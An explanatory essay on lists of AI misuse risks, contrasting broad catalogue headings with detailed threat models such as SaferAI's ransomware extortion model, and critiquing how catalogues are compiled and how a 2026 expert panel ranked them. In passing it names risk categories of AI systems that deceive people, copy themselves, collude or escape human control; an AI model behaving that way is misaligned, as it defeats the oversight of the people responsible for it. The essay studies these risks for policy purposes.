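# Lists of AI misuse risks and the threat models they leave out

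## What a risk category says and what a threat model says

Governments, AI companies and researchers publish lists of the harms that artificial intelligence might cause or make worse. Legislators and company safety teams draw on these lists when they decide which dangers to regulate, test for or guard against. Most of the lists are short and look alike. Biological weapons and cyberattacks appear on nearly all of them, often next to the danger that people lose control of an AI system. A published list of this kind is a risk catalogue, and each heading in it is a category. (Some catalogues are long: the MIT AI Risk Repository, a compilation of earlier work, holds over 1,700 entries, according to Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*.)

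A threat model is narrower and more detailed than a risk category. It describes one kind of attacker, including the attacker's means, the steps they take, whom they harm and how much damage results. One category can include many such attacks, and they may differ in almost everything that matters for preventing them.

### One catalogue line and its blanks

A typical entry in a catalogue of AI risks is "AI could help with cyberattacks", and real entries come close to this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a long review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, but most people encounter it through summaries. A summary by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, also titled *International AI safety report 2026*, gives malicious use a single bullet point, with cyberattacks as the example. A press release for the report, AAP's *2026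 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, gives slightly more detail, naming criminals as the attackers and mentioning that AI could help them write harmful code and find flaws in software.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for companies that make the most advanced AI models, has a category called "cyber offence". It covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks that AI makes easier to start or more damaging, including attacks on critical infrastructure. Even this careful definition includes both a gang that wants a ransom and an intelligence service that keeps hidden access to a power grid. Those two attackers need different skills, choose different victims and call for different defences.

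Comparing the line with a worked example shows how much is missing. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation SaferAI, sets out nine kinds of attack. In one of the more ordinary ones, a criminal group extorts money from a small firm.

| | "AI could help with cyberattacks" | A criminal group extorts a small firm |
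|---|---|---|
| Actor | Blank | About ten people with roughly $1 million in resources, who rent their extortion software from a larger gang |
| Target | Blank | A firm with 75–250 staff and $10–50 million in yearly revenue |
| Method | "Cyberattacks" | Break in through a known software flaw, copy the firm's files, lock the originals and demand payment |
| Steps | Blank | Eleven, from choosing a victim to locking the files; failure at any one of them ends the attack |
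| Defences | Blank | The basics, done reasonably well |
| Baseline (without AI) | Blank | About 10 such groups, each making about 200 attempts a year |
| Uplift (what AI adds) | "Could help" | A separate estimate for the number of groups, their attempts, their chance of success and the damage |
| Size of harm | Blank | A ransom of around $100,000 from a firm that pays |

The figures in the right-hand column are rough estimates. For the number of groups, Murray and colleagues start from about 700 customers of the large ransom gangs. They guess that some 200 of these are teams of about ten people, that 40% of those teams go after firms of this size, that 40% of those both steal and lock files, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw. That leaves about 10 groups, with a plausible range from 1 to 40. They calculate yearly attempts in three ways, getting 150 from staff time, 350 from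 known successful attacks, and 400 from the income such a team would need to keep going. Hardly anyone records failed attempts, so they settle on 200, with a range from 75 to 500.

The model then treats harm as a product:

yearly harm = number of groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success

To work out the number of attempts, Murray and colleagues assume that about 10% succeed technically and that about 30% of those victims then pay. With the middle values, 10 groups make 2,000 attempts a year, 200 of them work, 60 firms pay, and the groups collect about $6 million. This rough figure leaves out lost business and repairs, and it uses only the middle values, while SaferAI's own estimates come from simulations over the full ranges. Those ranges are wide enough that multiplying the first two factors gives 75 attempts a year at the low ends and 20,000 at the high ends.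 Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

The main reason given for publishing numerical estimates is that experts can use them to find exactly where they disagree, and this seems right. Someone who thinks 700 is far too low can say so, put in another figure and see what changes. It is harder to disagree as usefully with a claim like "AI could help with cyberattacks".

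### The basic terms

Risk analysts usually divide such an account into hazard, event and consequence, and Chin (2025) does the same in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. A hazard is a potential source of harm. For cyberattacks, Chin's hazard is an AI model with offensive hacking abilities, the event is an attack, and the consequences include damaged infrastructure and broken supply chains. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant abilities, the event is the release of a harmful agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin counts the abilities as a hazard rather than a harm because the same biological knowledge also serves medical research. The ordered steps from hazard to harm make up a pathway.

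Both of Chin's examples are misuse, meaning that a person deliberately uses AI to do harm. Misuse excludes accidents and cases where an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it.

"Risk" has competing definitions. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, use one from an international safety standard, which defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. They also cite Kaplan and Garrick (1981), who described a risk by what can happen, how likely it is, and what follows if it does. Chin uses the wording of a different standard, "effect of uncertainty on objectives". Touzet and colleagues object that this wording covers good outcomes as well as bad ones, and that the standard behind it mainly concerns an organisation's own affairs. The safety definition fits AI better, since many of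 the people at risk have nothing to do with the developer. Under that definition, a bare catalogue heading such as "cyberattacks" names an area where risks might be found but does not yet describe one, because it gives neither a probability nor a severity.

The baseline is the level of risk, or of an attacker's ability, without the AI system, and uplift is what the system adds. The companion paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets the baseline at a world where attackers get no help from language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots). According to Zhang, debates about releasing a new model often use a different comparison, which is how much that model adds to what people can already obtain.

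The choice between these baselines can reverse the answer. Suppose two AI models are equally good at finding software flaws, and one is already free to download. Releasing the other would help attackers a great deal compared with a world without AI, but it may give them almost no extra help compared with the world as it is. A claim about uplift therefore means little without a stated baseline. A no-AI baseline is also getting harder to measure, because newer crime statistics will increasingly include attackers who use AI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues relied mostly on statistics from before attackers widely used it.

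A bottleneck is a step that is hard enough, or takes enough resources, to decide whether the attempt succeeds. Murray, Barrett and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from earlier research on AI and hacking that counts any step as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the attack's total resources. They think the chance of failing at a step may be a more widely usable measure.

In the extortion case, an AI model can write a fluent ransom demand. But when Murray, Quarks and colleagues had language models play security specialists and estimate the effect of AI, the simulated specialists expected almost no gain from better demands. The gangs already have working templates, and whether a firm pays depends on its money, backups and insurance. Simulated experts are weak evidence, but the reasoning is easy to follow, and it suggests that a safeguard against AI-written ransom notes would protect few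 firms from this gang.

The last term is capability evaluation, a test of what an AI model can do. Developers run automated sets of tasks or have specialists probe the model for dangerous behaviour. In an uplift trial, they compare how well people do a task with and without the model. Touzet and colleagues insist that abilities are sources of risk and not risks themselves, so a test score is one input to a calculation of harm. In the table, a high score on a set of hacking puzzles is relevant to the uplift row but adds nothing to what is known about the actor, the target or the defences.

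Zhang would go further and have evaluators describe the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before running any test. This seems a modest request. Help that turns a novice into a competent attacker may be worthless to someone who was already competent, so a result for "attackers" in general is hard to interpret.

### Threat model or risk model

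Writers on AI use "threat model" and "risk model" for much the same thing, though some prefer one term. The glossary of the European Commission's chapter defines risk modelling as a structured way of specifying the pathways through which a risk might become real. It notes that people often call this threat modelling, but avoids that term because it "has a specific meaning in cybersecurity", which the drafters do not explain.

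In computer security, threat modelling traditionally starts from a system that someone wants to protect, such as a bank's website. The analyst asks who might attack it, where they could get in and what would stop them. One classic tool is the attack tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the possible ways of reaching it branching out below. The security specialist Bruce Schneier described it in 1999. This sense of threat modelling still appears in some writing about AI. A summary of the International AI Safety Report by IISD, a research institute, quotes the report as recommending threat modelling "to identify vulnerabilities".

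AI companies usually mean something different by "threat modelling". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, in which the term means working out how different attackers could use advanced AI to cause a catastrophe. Traditional threat modelling treats the computer system as the target, whereas in the company's version the AI model is the attacker's tool and the victim is someone else, perhaps a firm that has never bought any AI. A security engineer and an AI policy researcher can therefore agree that a company needs a threat model but expect two different documents.

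The European code contains both kinds of description. Its glossary describes one group of outside attackers against whom companies should secure their models. They are comparable to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with their own attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. This group closely resembles the gang in the table. The code's list of dangers to the public, however, describes the attackers only as "malicious actors". Companies are left to supply the missing details in the scenarios that the code separately asks them to develop.

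Chin also keeps the terms apart because "threat model" implies a hostile actor, and some AI risks have none. Data centres can raise carbon emissions without anyone intending it. AI systems could also take over so much paid work that people gradually lose control of their own lives, through decisions that each looked sensible at the time. Accounts like these still have steps and consequences, but no hostile actor. Touzet and colleagues define threat modelling as the branch of risk modelling that deals with adversaries who intend harm, so every threat model is also a risk model, but not vice versa. Risk models that also attach probabilities and amounts of harm to their steps, as SaferAI's do, are quantitative risk models.

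### Which decisions need the detail

Nobody in this debate proposes discarding the catalogues. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers start with them, so that no known danger is left out without a stated reason. Developers would then search for unlisted dangers and turn the most severe and probable ones into step-by-step scenarios.

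That order of work sounds sensible, but it does not settle how much detail a particular decision-maker needs. Detailed models are expensive to build. Murray, Barrett and colleagues also concede that detail can make a model less accurate, because an analyst who writes out specific steps will miss some routes that an expert's overall judgement would have allowed for. But a decision-maker who stops at the risk category may pay for the wrong test or guard a step that was never difficult.

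A parliament may have to decide whether a law on AI should mention biological weapons. A developer has to choose which abilities to test, and later whether a model is safe enough to release. The small firm in the table has to choose between fixing its software faster and keeping better backups. For which of these decisions is a category enough, without anyone working out the pathway?

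## How the catalogues are made and why they look alike

A parliament that borrows its headings from a catalogue relies on whoever chose them. Three methods of choosing are common: experts agree on the headings, researchers merge existing lists, or researchers start from records such as incident reports and laws and sort each one into a category, which they call "coding".

Experts chose the headings of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Bengio and colleagues sent early drafts to outside specialists. A panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations then commented on a combined draft, as did senior researchers, companies and civil society groups. The writing team kept full control of the content. A group like this can list a danger that nobody has yet seen, but outsiders can seldom check why it kept one heading and dropped another.

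Catalogues built from incidents are easier to check. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) describes two of them. Li and colleagues (2025) sorted 499 publicly reported failures of generative AI by the type of harm, how it happened and who suffered it. Stanley and Lettie (2024), at the research organisation MITRE, worked from 135 incidents involving chatbots. An incident has a victim and a sequence of events, so these lists start with some of the detail that a bare category lacks. But they cannot include disasters that have never happened, and much of the worry about AI and biological weapons is about such disasters.

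Researchers can also classify policies by risk. A team from MIT and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has mapped over 1,000 AI governance documents to risk categories (*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, CSET, 2026). Because the team uses existing categories, its work can show which risks legislators write about but is unlikely to identify many new ones.

### How the headings changed

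*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, sorts threats by what an attacker would damage: digital security (hacking), physical security (attacks with drones and other machines) or political security (surveillance and propaganda). It has no separate category for biological weapons.

Five years later, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorted dangers by where they come from. Its headings were malicious use, an AI race between companies or armies, organisational risks (accidents and carelessness among the people who build AI) and rogue AIs that escape human control. Bioterrorism was now prominent under malicious use. Cyberwarfare went mainly under the AI race, as something competing militaries would do. The same state attack on a power grid therefore belongs under "digital security" in the earlier catalogue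 and "AI race" in the later one.

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024), based on a review of academic papers, sorts risks under 13 alphabetical headings, from control to warfare. Several, such as discrimination, the environment and harms to non-humans, have little to do with attackers. The 2026 international report has eight headings in three groups. The malicious use group covers AI-generated content and criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. The malfunctions group covers reliability and loss of control, and the systemic risks group covers the labour market and human autonomy.

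| Catalogue | Main headings | Where cyberattacks go | Where biological weapons go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Digital, physical and political security | Digital security | No heading |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023 | Malicious use, AI race, organisational risks, rogue AIs | Mainly AI race | Malicious use |
| Uuk and colleagues, 2024 | 13 headings, from control to warfare | Security | Warfare |
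| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | Their own heading under malicious use | A heading shared with chemical risks |

The word "systemic" has a different meaning in each of these lists, which can mislead anyone comparing them. Bengio and colleagues use it for effects on jobs and autonomy, and put cyberattacks in a different category. Uuk and colleagues apply it to all 13 of their headings, including the ones about security and war. The European Union's code of practice applies it to only four risks, including cyber offence.

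A catalogue can also drop a heading for reasons unrelated to the danger, so a missing heading doesn't show that experts stopped worrying about the risk. The 2025 edition of the international report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Those headings are missing from the 2026 edition because Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope to risks that arise "at the frontier of AI capabilities", partly to complement other work such as a new United Nations panel.

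### Inside the MIT AI Risk Repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository is the largest attempt to merge these lists. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. These figures match Version 4, from December 2025, the latest version that the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project, had listed as of August 2026.

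The work began with a search. In April 2024 the team looked through a large index of academic papers and seven preprint servers for documents that combined a term for AI, a word such as "taxonomy" or "framework", and a word such as "risk" or "harm". Together with papers from citations and experts' suggestions, this produced 17,288 records. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts with the help of software that learns from their decisions and moves promising papers to the front of the queue. They screened 7,945 records and stopped once the software no longer turned up anything relevant, leaving the other 9,343 unread. (One of four papers that they already knew they wanted sat several thousand places down the queue until they switched to a different model.)

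They then read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Recommendations since then have added 31 more. Of the 74 frameworks, only 21 came from the database search, while 40 came from recommendations and 13 from following citations. Recommendations and citations are a reasonable way to find obscure reports, but the collection partly reflects what people in the field already knew about.

The team also left out documents on a single category of risk, because it wanted broad classifications. This rule would exclude even a detailed study of biological weapons or a set of cyberattack models like SaferAI's. The repository therefore collects the kind of document least likely to contain a threat model, and its thin entries are weak evidence of how much detail exists elsewhere.

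In the next step, extraction, one person copied each risk from its document in the original wording, with its category, description and page number. The team did not try to remove overlaps, so if ten frameworks each mention privacy, the database has at least ten entries on privacy. It also counts both categories and their subcategories, so the 1,725 entries must cover far fewer distinct dangers. Slattery and colleagues set aside 87 entries that did not fit their definition of risk, including one that read only "governance - regulation".

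Coders then classified the entries twice. The causal classification records what causes the risk (a human, an AI system, or something else or unclear), whether the outcome is intentional, and whether the risk occurs before or after the AI system is released. About 86% of the entries had enough information to be classified this way. AI systems were the cause in 42% of cases and humans in 38%, and 62% of the risks occurred after release.

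The domain classification records the kind of hazard or harm. The seven domains are:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

The team built it from Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks, which had six areas, and changed the headings whenever entries did not fit. The domains overlap. AI-written disinformation, for example, could count as misinformation or as misuse. The coder puts each entry only in the most relevant domain.

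The ransom gang in SaferAI's model would get the causal codes human, intentional and after release, and so would an intelligence service hiding inside a power grid. For the domain, the gang's extortion by hacking seems to fit either "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" or a neighbouring subdomain that covers fraud and blackmail. The intelligence service would probably go under the first. One reviewer coded each entry, and Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way.

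According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, each entry links a risk to the title and authors of its source, supporting quotations, page numbers and the two classifications. It does not give the risk's likelihood or severity. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), the preprint that preceded the journal paper, adds that the classifications do not capture the type of harm, such as deaths or economic loss, or the "threat vectors (e.g., bio, cyber)". An entry's original text may mention either of these, but users cannot sort the database by them.

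### Why biological weapons and cyberattacks recur

Biological weapons and cyberattacks are less dominant in the research literature than in government and company lists. In the 2025 update of the preprint, Slattery and colleagues found the subdomain for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm in 57% of the 65 documents then in the collection. Unfair discrimination appeared in 63% and loss of privacy in 59%. At most 57% mention biological weapons, since documents that mention only hacking or only autonomous weapons also count towards that figure. Although this is the largest collection of AI risk lists, finding out how many of them mention biology would require going back to the entries.

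The narrower question is therefore why these two dangers nearly always appear in lists about the most capable models and the worst outcomes. The obvious explanation is that an epidemic or a failed power grid could hurt a great many people, and a short list should start with the worst cases.

The repository's coding gives this some support. The overview by Hendrycks and colleagues, which is explicitly about catastrophes, covers only six of the 24 subdomains, including the one on cyberattacks and weapons. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (Shevlane and colleagues, 2023) covers just two, including that one. But a 2023 review of risks from artificial general intelligence (AI that would match people at most mental work) focuses on AI that people fail to control. It has no entry for malicious use of any kind, although some of the dangers it discusses are as bad as any. Authors seem to list weapons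 for their severity only when they are already thinking about people who want to do harm.

The severity of the risks is also mostly assumed. Only eight of the 65 documents explicitly defined risk, and listing a danger does not always mean that it was judged serious. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the forerunner of the international report, included some kinds of malicious use for completeness even where the evidence suggested that they "may currently not be serious risks at all". This was sensible for a first survey, but it means that a count of headings will include a few risks whose seriousness was in doubt.

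Another possible explanation is that these dangers are easy to test for. A developer can give a model questions about viruses or a set of hacking puzzles and get a score, but nobody can test for damage to democracy in an afternoon. The paper by Shevlane and colleagues fits this explanation because it is about testing, but it is also about extreme risks, so it fits the severity explanation equally well.

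The rest of the evidence counts against the testing explanation. The 2018 report included hacking before AI companies routinely tested language models for it. Discrimination and offensive language are at least as easy to test for, but they are not on the short lists of extreme dangers. A 2023 safety assessment of Chinese language models by researchers at Tsinghua University covers discrimination, privacy, misinformation and system failures, but has nothing under malicious actors. Test results do not explain how a heading first got into the catalogues, but they may help keep it prominent by giving later catalogues evidence to cite. For example, Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons.

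The remaining explanation is that the catalogues reuse earlier work. Of the 65 documents, 20 were surveys of existing literature and seven were systematic reviews, so at least 27 drew their contents from earlier work. Another 25 did not describe their method in detail, and only seven relied mainly on consulting experts. Some documents are also closely related. Weidinger and colleagues published taxonomies in 2021 and 2022 that cover the same 13 subdomains, then a third in 2023. All three count separately towards the 57%. The 2022 version also became the starting point for the repository's own domains.

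Governments reuse earlier lists too. Bengio and colleagues trace the focus of their 2026 report to the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued after a summit on AI safety in 2023. The declaration emphasised misuse, control and cybersecurity, and singled out biotechnology. The same summit commissioned the report, so the overlap between the two is only weak evidence that the experts reached the same view independently.

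Copying doesn't fully explain the similarity, because people choose what to copy. The 2026 report kept cyberattacks and biological weapons from the 2025 edition but dropped privacy and bias. Probably, writers first put these two dangers on lists about the most capable AI because they presumed them to be severe, and copying then spread them much further than fresh analysis would have. If so, finding biological weapons on twenty lists should raise a reader's confidence a little, perhaps as much as three or four independent judgements would, but certainly not as much as twenty.

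### The case for catalogues

The catalogues are still useful even if their headings are not independent. The strongest argument for them is that they can help people who work on AI risk, who often misunderstand each other, agree on terms. Slattery and colleagues compare these misunderstandings to a known problem in psychology, where researchers use one name for different things and different names for one thing. Their example is "privacy", which can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to a government watching its citizens. An engineer can reduce leaks without doing anything about surveillance. Two officials who agree that a law should "protect privacy" may discover only after writing it that they meant different things.

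A shared set of headings also lets people connect different kinds of records. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now maintains collections of incidents, safeguards, governance documents and expert opinions alongside the repository, and is building a tool that links them through common categories. With this, a regulator could look up a subdomain and see whether real incidents have occurred there and which laws mention it. That would be very laborious if every collection had its own vocabulary. (The sharing is not yet perfect. The project's website and the journal paper number the subdomains for fraud and for cyberattacks in opposite orders, so it is safer to cite them by name.)

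Catalogues are also good at catching omissions. A much-repeated figure comes from a press release by MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, which said that even the most thorough framework overlooked about 30% of the risks found across all of them. In the 2024 version of the preprint, the broadest document covered 16 of 23 subdomains, so the 30% is the share of subdomains it missed, not the share of individual risks. In the 2026 paper, the best framework covers 20 of 24 subdomains, which reduces the gap to about 17%.

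Average coverage matters more to someone who uses a single list. A typical framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains. Risks from interactions between AI systems appear in only 7% of frameworks, and the welfare of AI systems appears in 3%. The 2025 edition of the international report covered 11 subdomains by the coders' count, and the taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues covered 17. The eight headings of the 2026 edition would fit into roughly seven subdomains, partly because the repository puts cyberattacks and biological weapons in one subdomain.

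Some of these gaps are deliberate. A paper on how AI systems might collude need not cover carbon emissions, and leaving them out lowers the average but isn't an oversight. But a developer that tests only for the dangers on its preferred list may be ignoring the others without having decided to. Slattery and colleagues suggest that companies go through all 24 subdomains when they review a design, and that auditors ask what a company has done about each relevant one. This is an easy way to follow the advice of Campos and colleagues that developers give a reason for each omission.

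A reviewer can also use the checklist without describing a pathway to harm. To notice that a safety plan leaves out fraud, the reviewer only has to know that fraud exists and that the plan doesn't mention it. But such a simple check is also easy to pass. The repository's coverage counts give one sentence about cyberattacks the same mark as a chapter, and a company could likewise tick all 24 boxes with a sentence on each. The checklist also can't help a company with money to deal with only three risks decide which to choose. Slattery and colleagues say the field still needs to assess how severe and how likely the risks are, and a 2026 survey of experts has begun to do so.

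## What happens when experts rank the categories

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries how much harm each of the MIT repository's 24 subdomains might cause by 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts fill in a questionnaire on their own, read each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers.

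The study had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Panellists needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications. About 45% worked at universities and 4% at the companies that build the most advanced AI, and nearly four in five lived in Europe or North America. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. "Weapons and cyberattacks", the study's short name for the subdomain that also includes biological weapons, had 84 raters.

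For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity. Putting 20 points on the top level meant a 20% chance of catastrophic harm from that risk within five years. The scale describes each level for ten kinds of harm, including damage to privacy, the environment and democracy. Two of the ten look like this:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
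| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

Each expert did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations carry on as they are and add no new safeguards for AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately didn't define these efforts further because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would sway the answers. They accept that experts may therefore have pictured quite different policies.

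### The top of the list

These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | Same chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
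| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means AI systems that can, for example, deceive people, design weapons or spread copies of themselves. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems, and "power centralisation" means AI concentrates wealth and control in a few hands.

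The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Pragmatic mitigations lowered the average severity of every risk, but none fell below 5% and five stayed above 10%. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12%, and power centralisation and inequality were each at 11%.

The experts also picked the three risks that worried them most, this time from the whole list and not only from their own fields. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and "loss of consensus reality", in which people stop agreeing on basic facts, each got 21.6%. The vote and the severity ratings sometimes differed widely. Overreliance on AI came eighth in the vote but 20th by severity.

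Finally, the panel rated who is exposed to each risk and who should deal with it. It rated AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose AI and governments as the most responsible for addressing the risks. National security was among the sectors rated most vulnerable to weapons and cyberattacks. These ratings partly identify the targets, which a category name alone doesn't do, though "national security" is still very broad.

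The study supports putting weapons and cyberattacks near the top of a list. Specialists rated the risk as severe, and the wider panel chose it more often than any other. Many panellists have presumably read the same catalogues, so this isn't fully independent evidence, but they had to give numbers and could revise them after reading objections. It is much less clear that the ranking supports any finer conclusion.

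### A near tie

The average severity of the top five categories differs by only 0.05 on a five-point scale, and three of them tie to two decimal places. Their estimated chances of catastrophe differ more, but 17% falls inside all five intervals. Those intervals show how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts, but they don't account for the possibility that the whole panel is wrong.

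Some of the differences are probably real. Dangerous capabilities and false information have almost the same average severity, but their chances of catastrophe are nearly nine points apart. The panel seems to expect false information to do moderate harm fairly reliably, and dangerous capabilities to do either less harm or much more.

The average doesn't show this because it treats every step on the scale as equal. Moving from level 2 to level 3 adds at most $100 million of financial loss, whereas moving from level 4 to level 5 adds at least $90 billion. The percentages are therefore more useful than the averages to someone who cares mainly about the worst cases. Ranked by percentage, competitive dynamics drops from a tie for first place to below power centralisation.

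### What counts as a catastrophe

Another problem with the percentages is that "catastrophic" covers very different events. A pandemic that kills just over a million people counts the same as a series of bank hacks that costs $100 billion and kills nobody. Treating those thresholds as equivalent would value each death at $100,000, far less than governments in rich countries usually assume when they assess safety rules. A health ministry can't work out from the 21.0% how likely an AI-assisted pandemic is.

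Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not match. They suggest that a permanent authoritarian takeover, which also sits at level 5, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They argue that nobody can compare such different harms without a common scale, so they adapted the best scales they could find and tested the result on six experts who thought aloud as they answered. After that test they raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. This left a gap, so a loss of $50 billion has no level. They think that getting agreement on a better scale would take a separate Delphi study.

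Using a shared scale was reasonable, because otherwise each expert would have used a private idea of "severe" and the answers would have been even harder to compare. But it doesn't ensure that the experts had the same events in mind. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people rating the same risk may have imagined different pathways to the same threshold.

The experts' written comments suggest that this happened. One panellist argued that cyberattacks involving AI already do more than $20 billion of damage a year. The panellist took $20 billion a year to be the catastrophic level, apparently by dividing $100 billion by five years. On that reading, many ordinary crimes already add up to a catastrophe. Another panellist rating the same risk might have been thinking of a single terrible attack and given it a probability of a few percent.

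An average can hide disagreement among experts. In a hypothetical panel where one expert in seven was certain of catastrophe and the rest put its probability at 8%, the average would be about 21%, the same as if everyone had answered 21%. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes.

A comment on inequality points to a different problem with the scale. If a million software engineers who each earned $100,000 were out of work for a year, they would lose $100 billion, which would count as a catastrophe on the scale even if AI made society richer overall.

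The study also doesn't specify a baseline for harm. One panellist asked whether "harm" meant all harm or only the difference from a world without AI. Slattery (2026) announced the study on a discussion forum in *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, and a reader named Vasco Grilo asked there whether the probabilities would change much if they covered every source of risk and not just AI. If they wouldn't, AI may not have increased the dangers, and may only be associated with them because people now use it for nearly everything.

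That seems too strong as a general claim, but the study can't rule it out for any particular risk, because both of its scenarios are worlds with AI. A criminal who uses a chatbot to write emails, but would have robbed the same firm anyway, adds to total AI-related harm but hardly adds to uplift. The 21.0% is best read as the panel's level of worry about a subject, not as an estimate of the harm AI adds.

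### One disaster under three headings

The categories also overlap. Saeri and colleagues say the weapons and cyberattacks category covers the deliberate use of AI as a weapon, while dangerous capabilities covers harm that could come from misuse, accident or an AI system with the wrong goals. They concede that an AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. One panellist justified a high rating for dangerous capabilities by citing deaths from AI-enhanced drones in Ukraine, an example that seems to fit much better under weapons and cyberattacks.

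Competitive dynamics overlaps with the other two risks tied for first place because it is usually a cause of harm rather than a harm in itself. Suppose a company rushing to beat its rivals releases a model that provides dangerous information about viruses, and a terrorist uses it to start an epidemic. An expert could reasonably count that event under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, or weapons and cyberattacks. The three risks could therefore partly be the same disasters at different stages.

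The percentages therefore shouldn't be combined as if the risks were independent. Eighteen independent risks at 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn against this reading because they didn't ask about the combined chance and the outcomes are probably correlated. If the risks overlapped completely, the combined chance could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for dangerous capabilities alone.

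The size of the estimates is also open to doubt. Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but this is a weak test for a figure like 21%, since anything above about 2% would pass. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Saeri and colleagues reply that their definition was more lenient. One tournament counted only events that killed 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity, while a million deaths or a large enough financial loss is enough on the Delphi scale.

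The stricter definition could easily explain most of the gap, but probably not all of it. Earlier research cited by Saeri and colleagues found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) do. Some panellists had also volunteered for a survey about AI risk, and each rated the risks closest to their own work. The published figures can't separate the effect of the definition from the effect of who answered.

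On its web page for *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative team leads with the 18 risks rated as having at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe over five years. It adds that such a chance would be "intolerable" under most established approaches to risk. The paper is more careful, treating 10% as a convenient reference level and noting that small changes to the scale could push individual risks across it. An argument for regulation would therefore be stronger if it relied on the broad finding that a large panel expects serious harm from many sources, rather than on which risks reached 10%.

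### Lumping and splitting

A category's rank also depends on how much somebody decided to put in it. Suppose there are ten ways to cause a disaster with AI, each with a 2% chance over the next five years and each independent of the rest. The chance that at least one of them happens is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

Ten equally likely scenarios may each have less than a 5% chance of happening but a combined chance well above that. If a catalogue puts all ten under one heading, that heading will rank well above a rival risk with a 5% chance. The rival will rank first if the catalogue lists the scenarios separately, with all ten tied behind it, even though the risks are the same.

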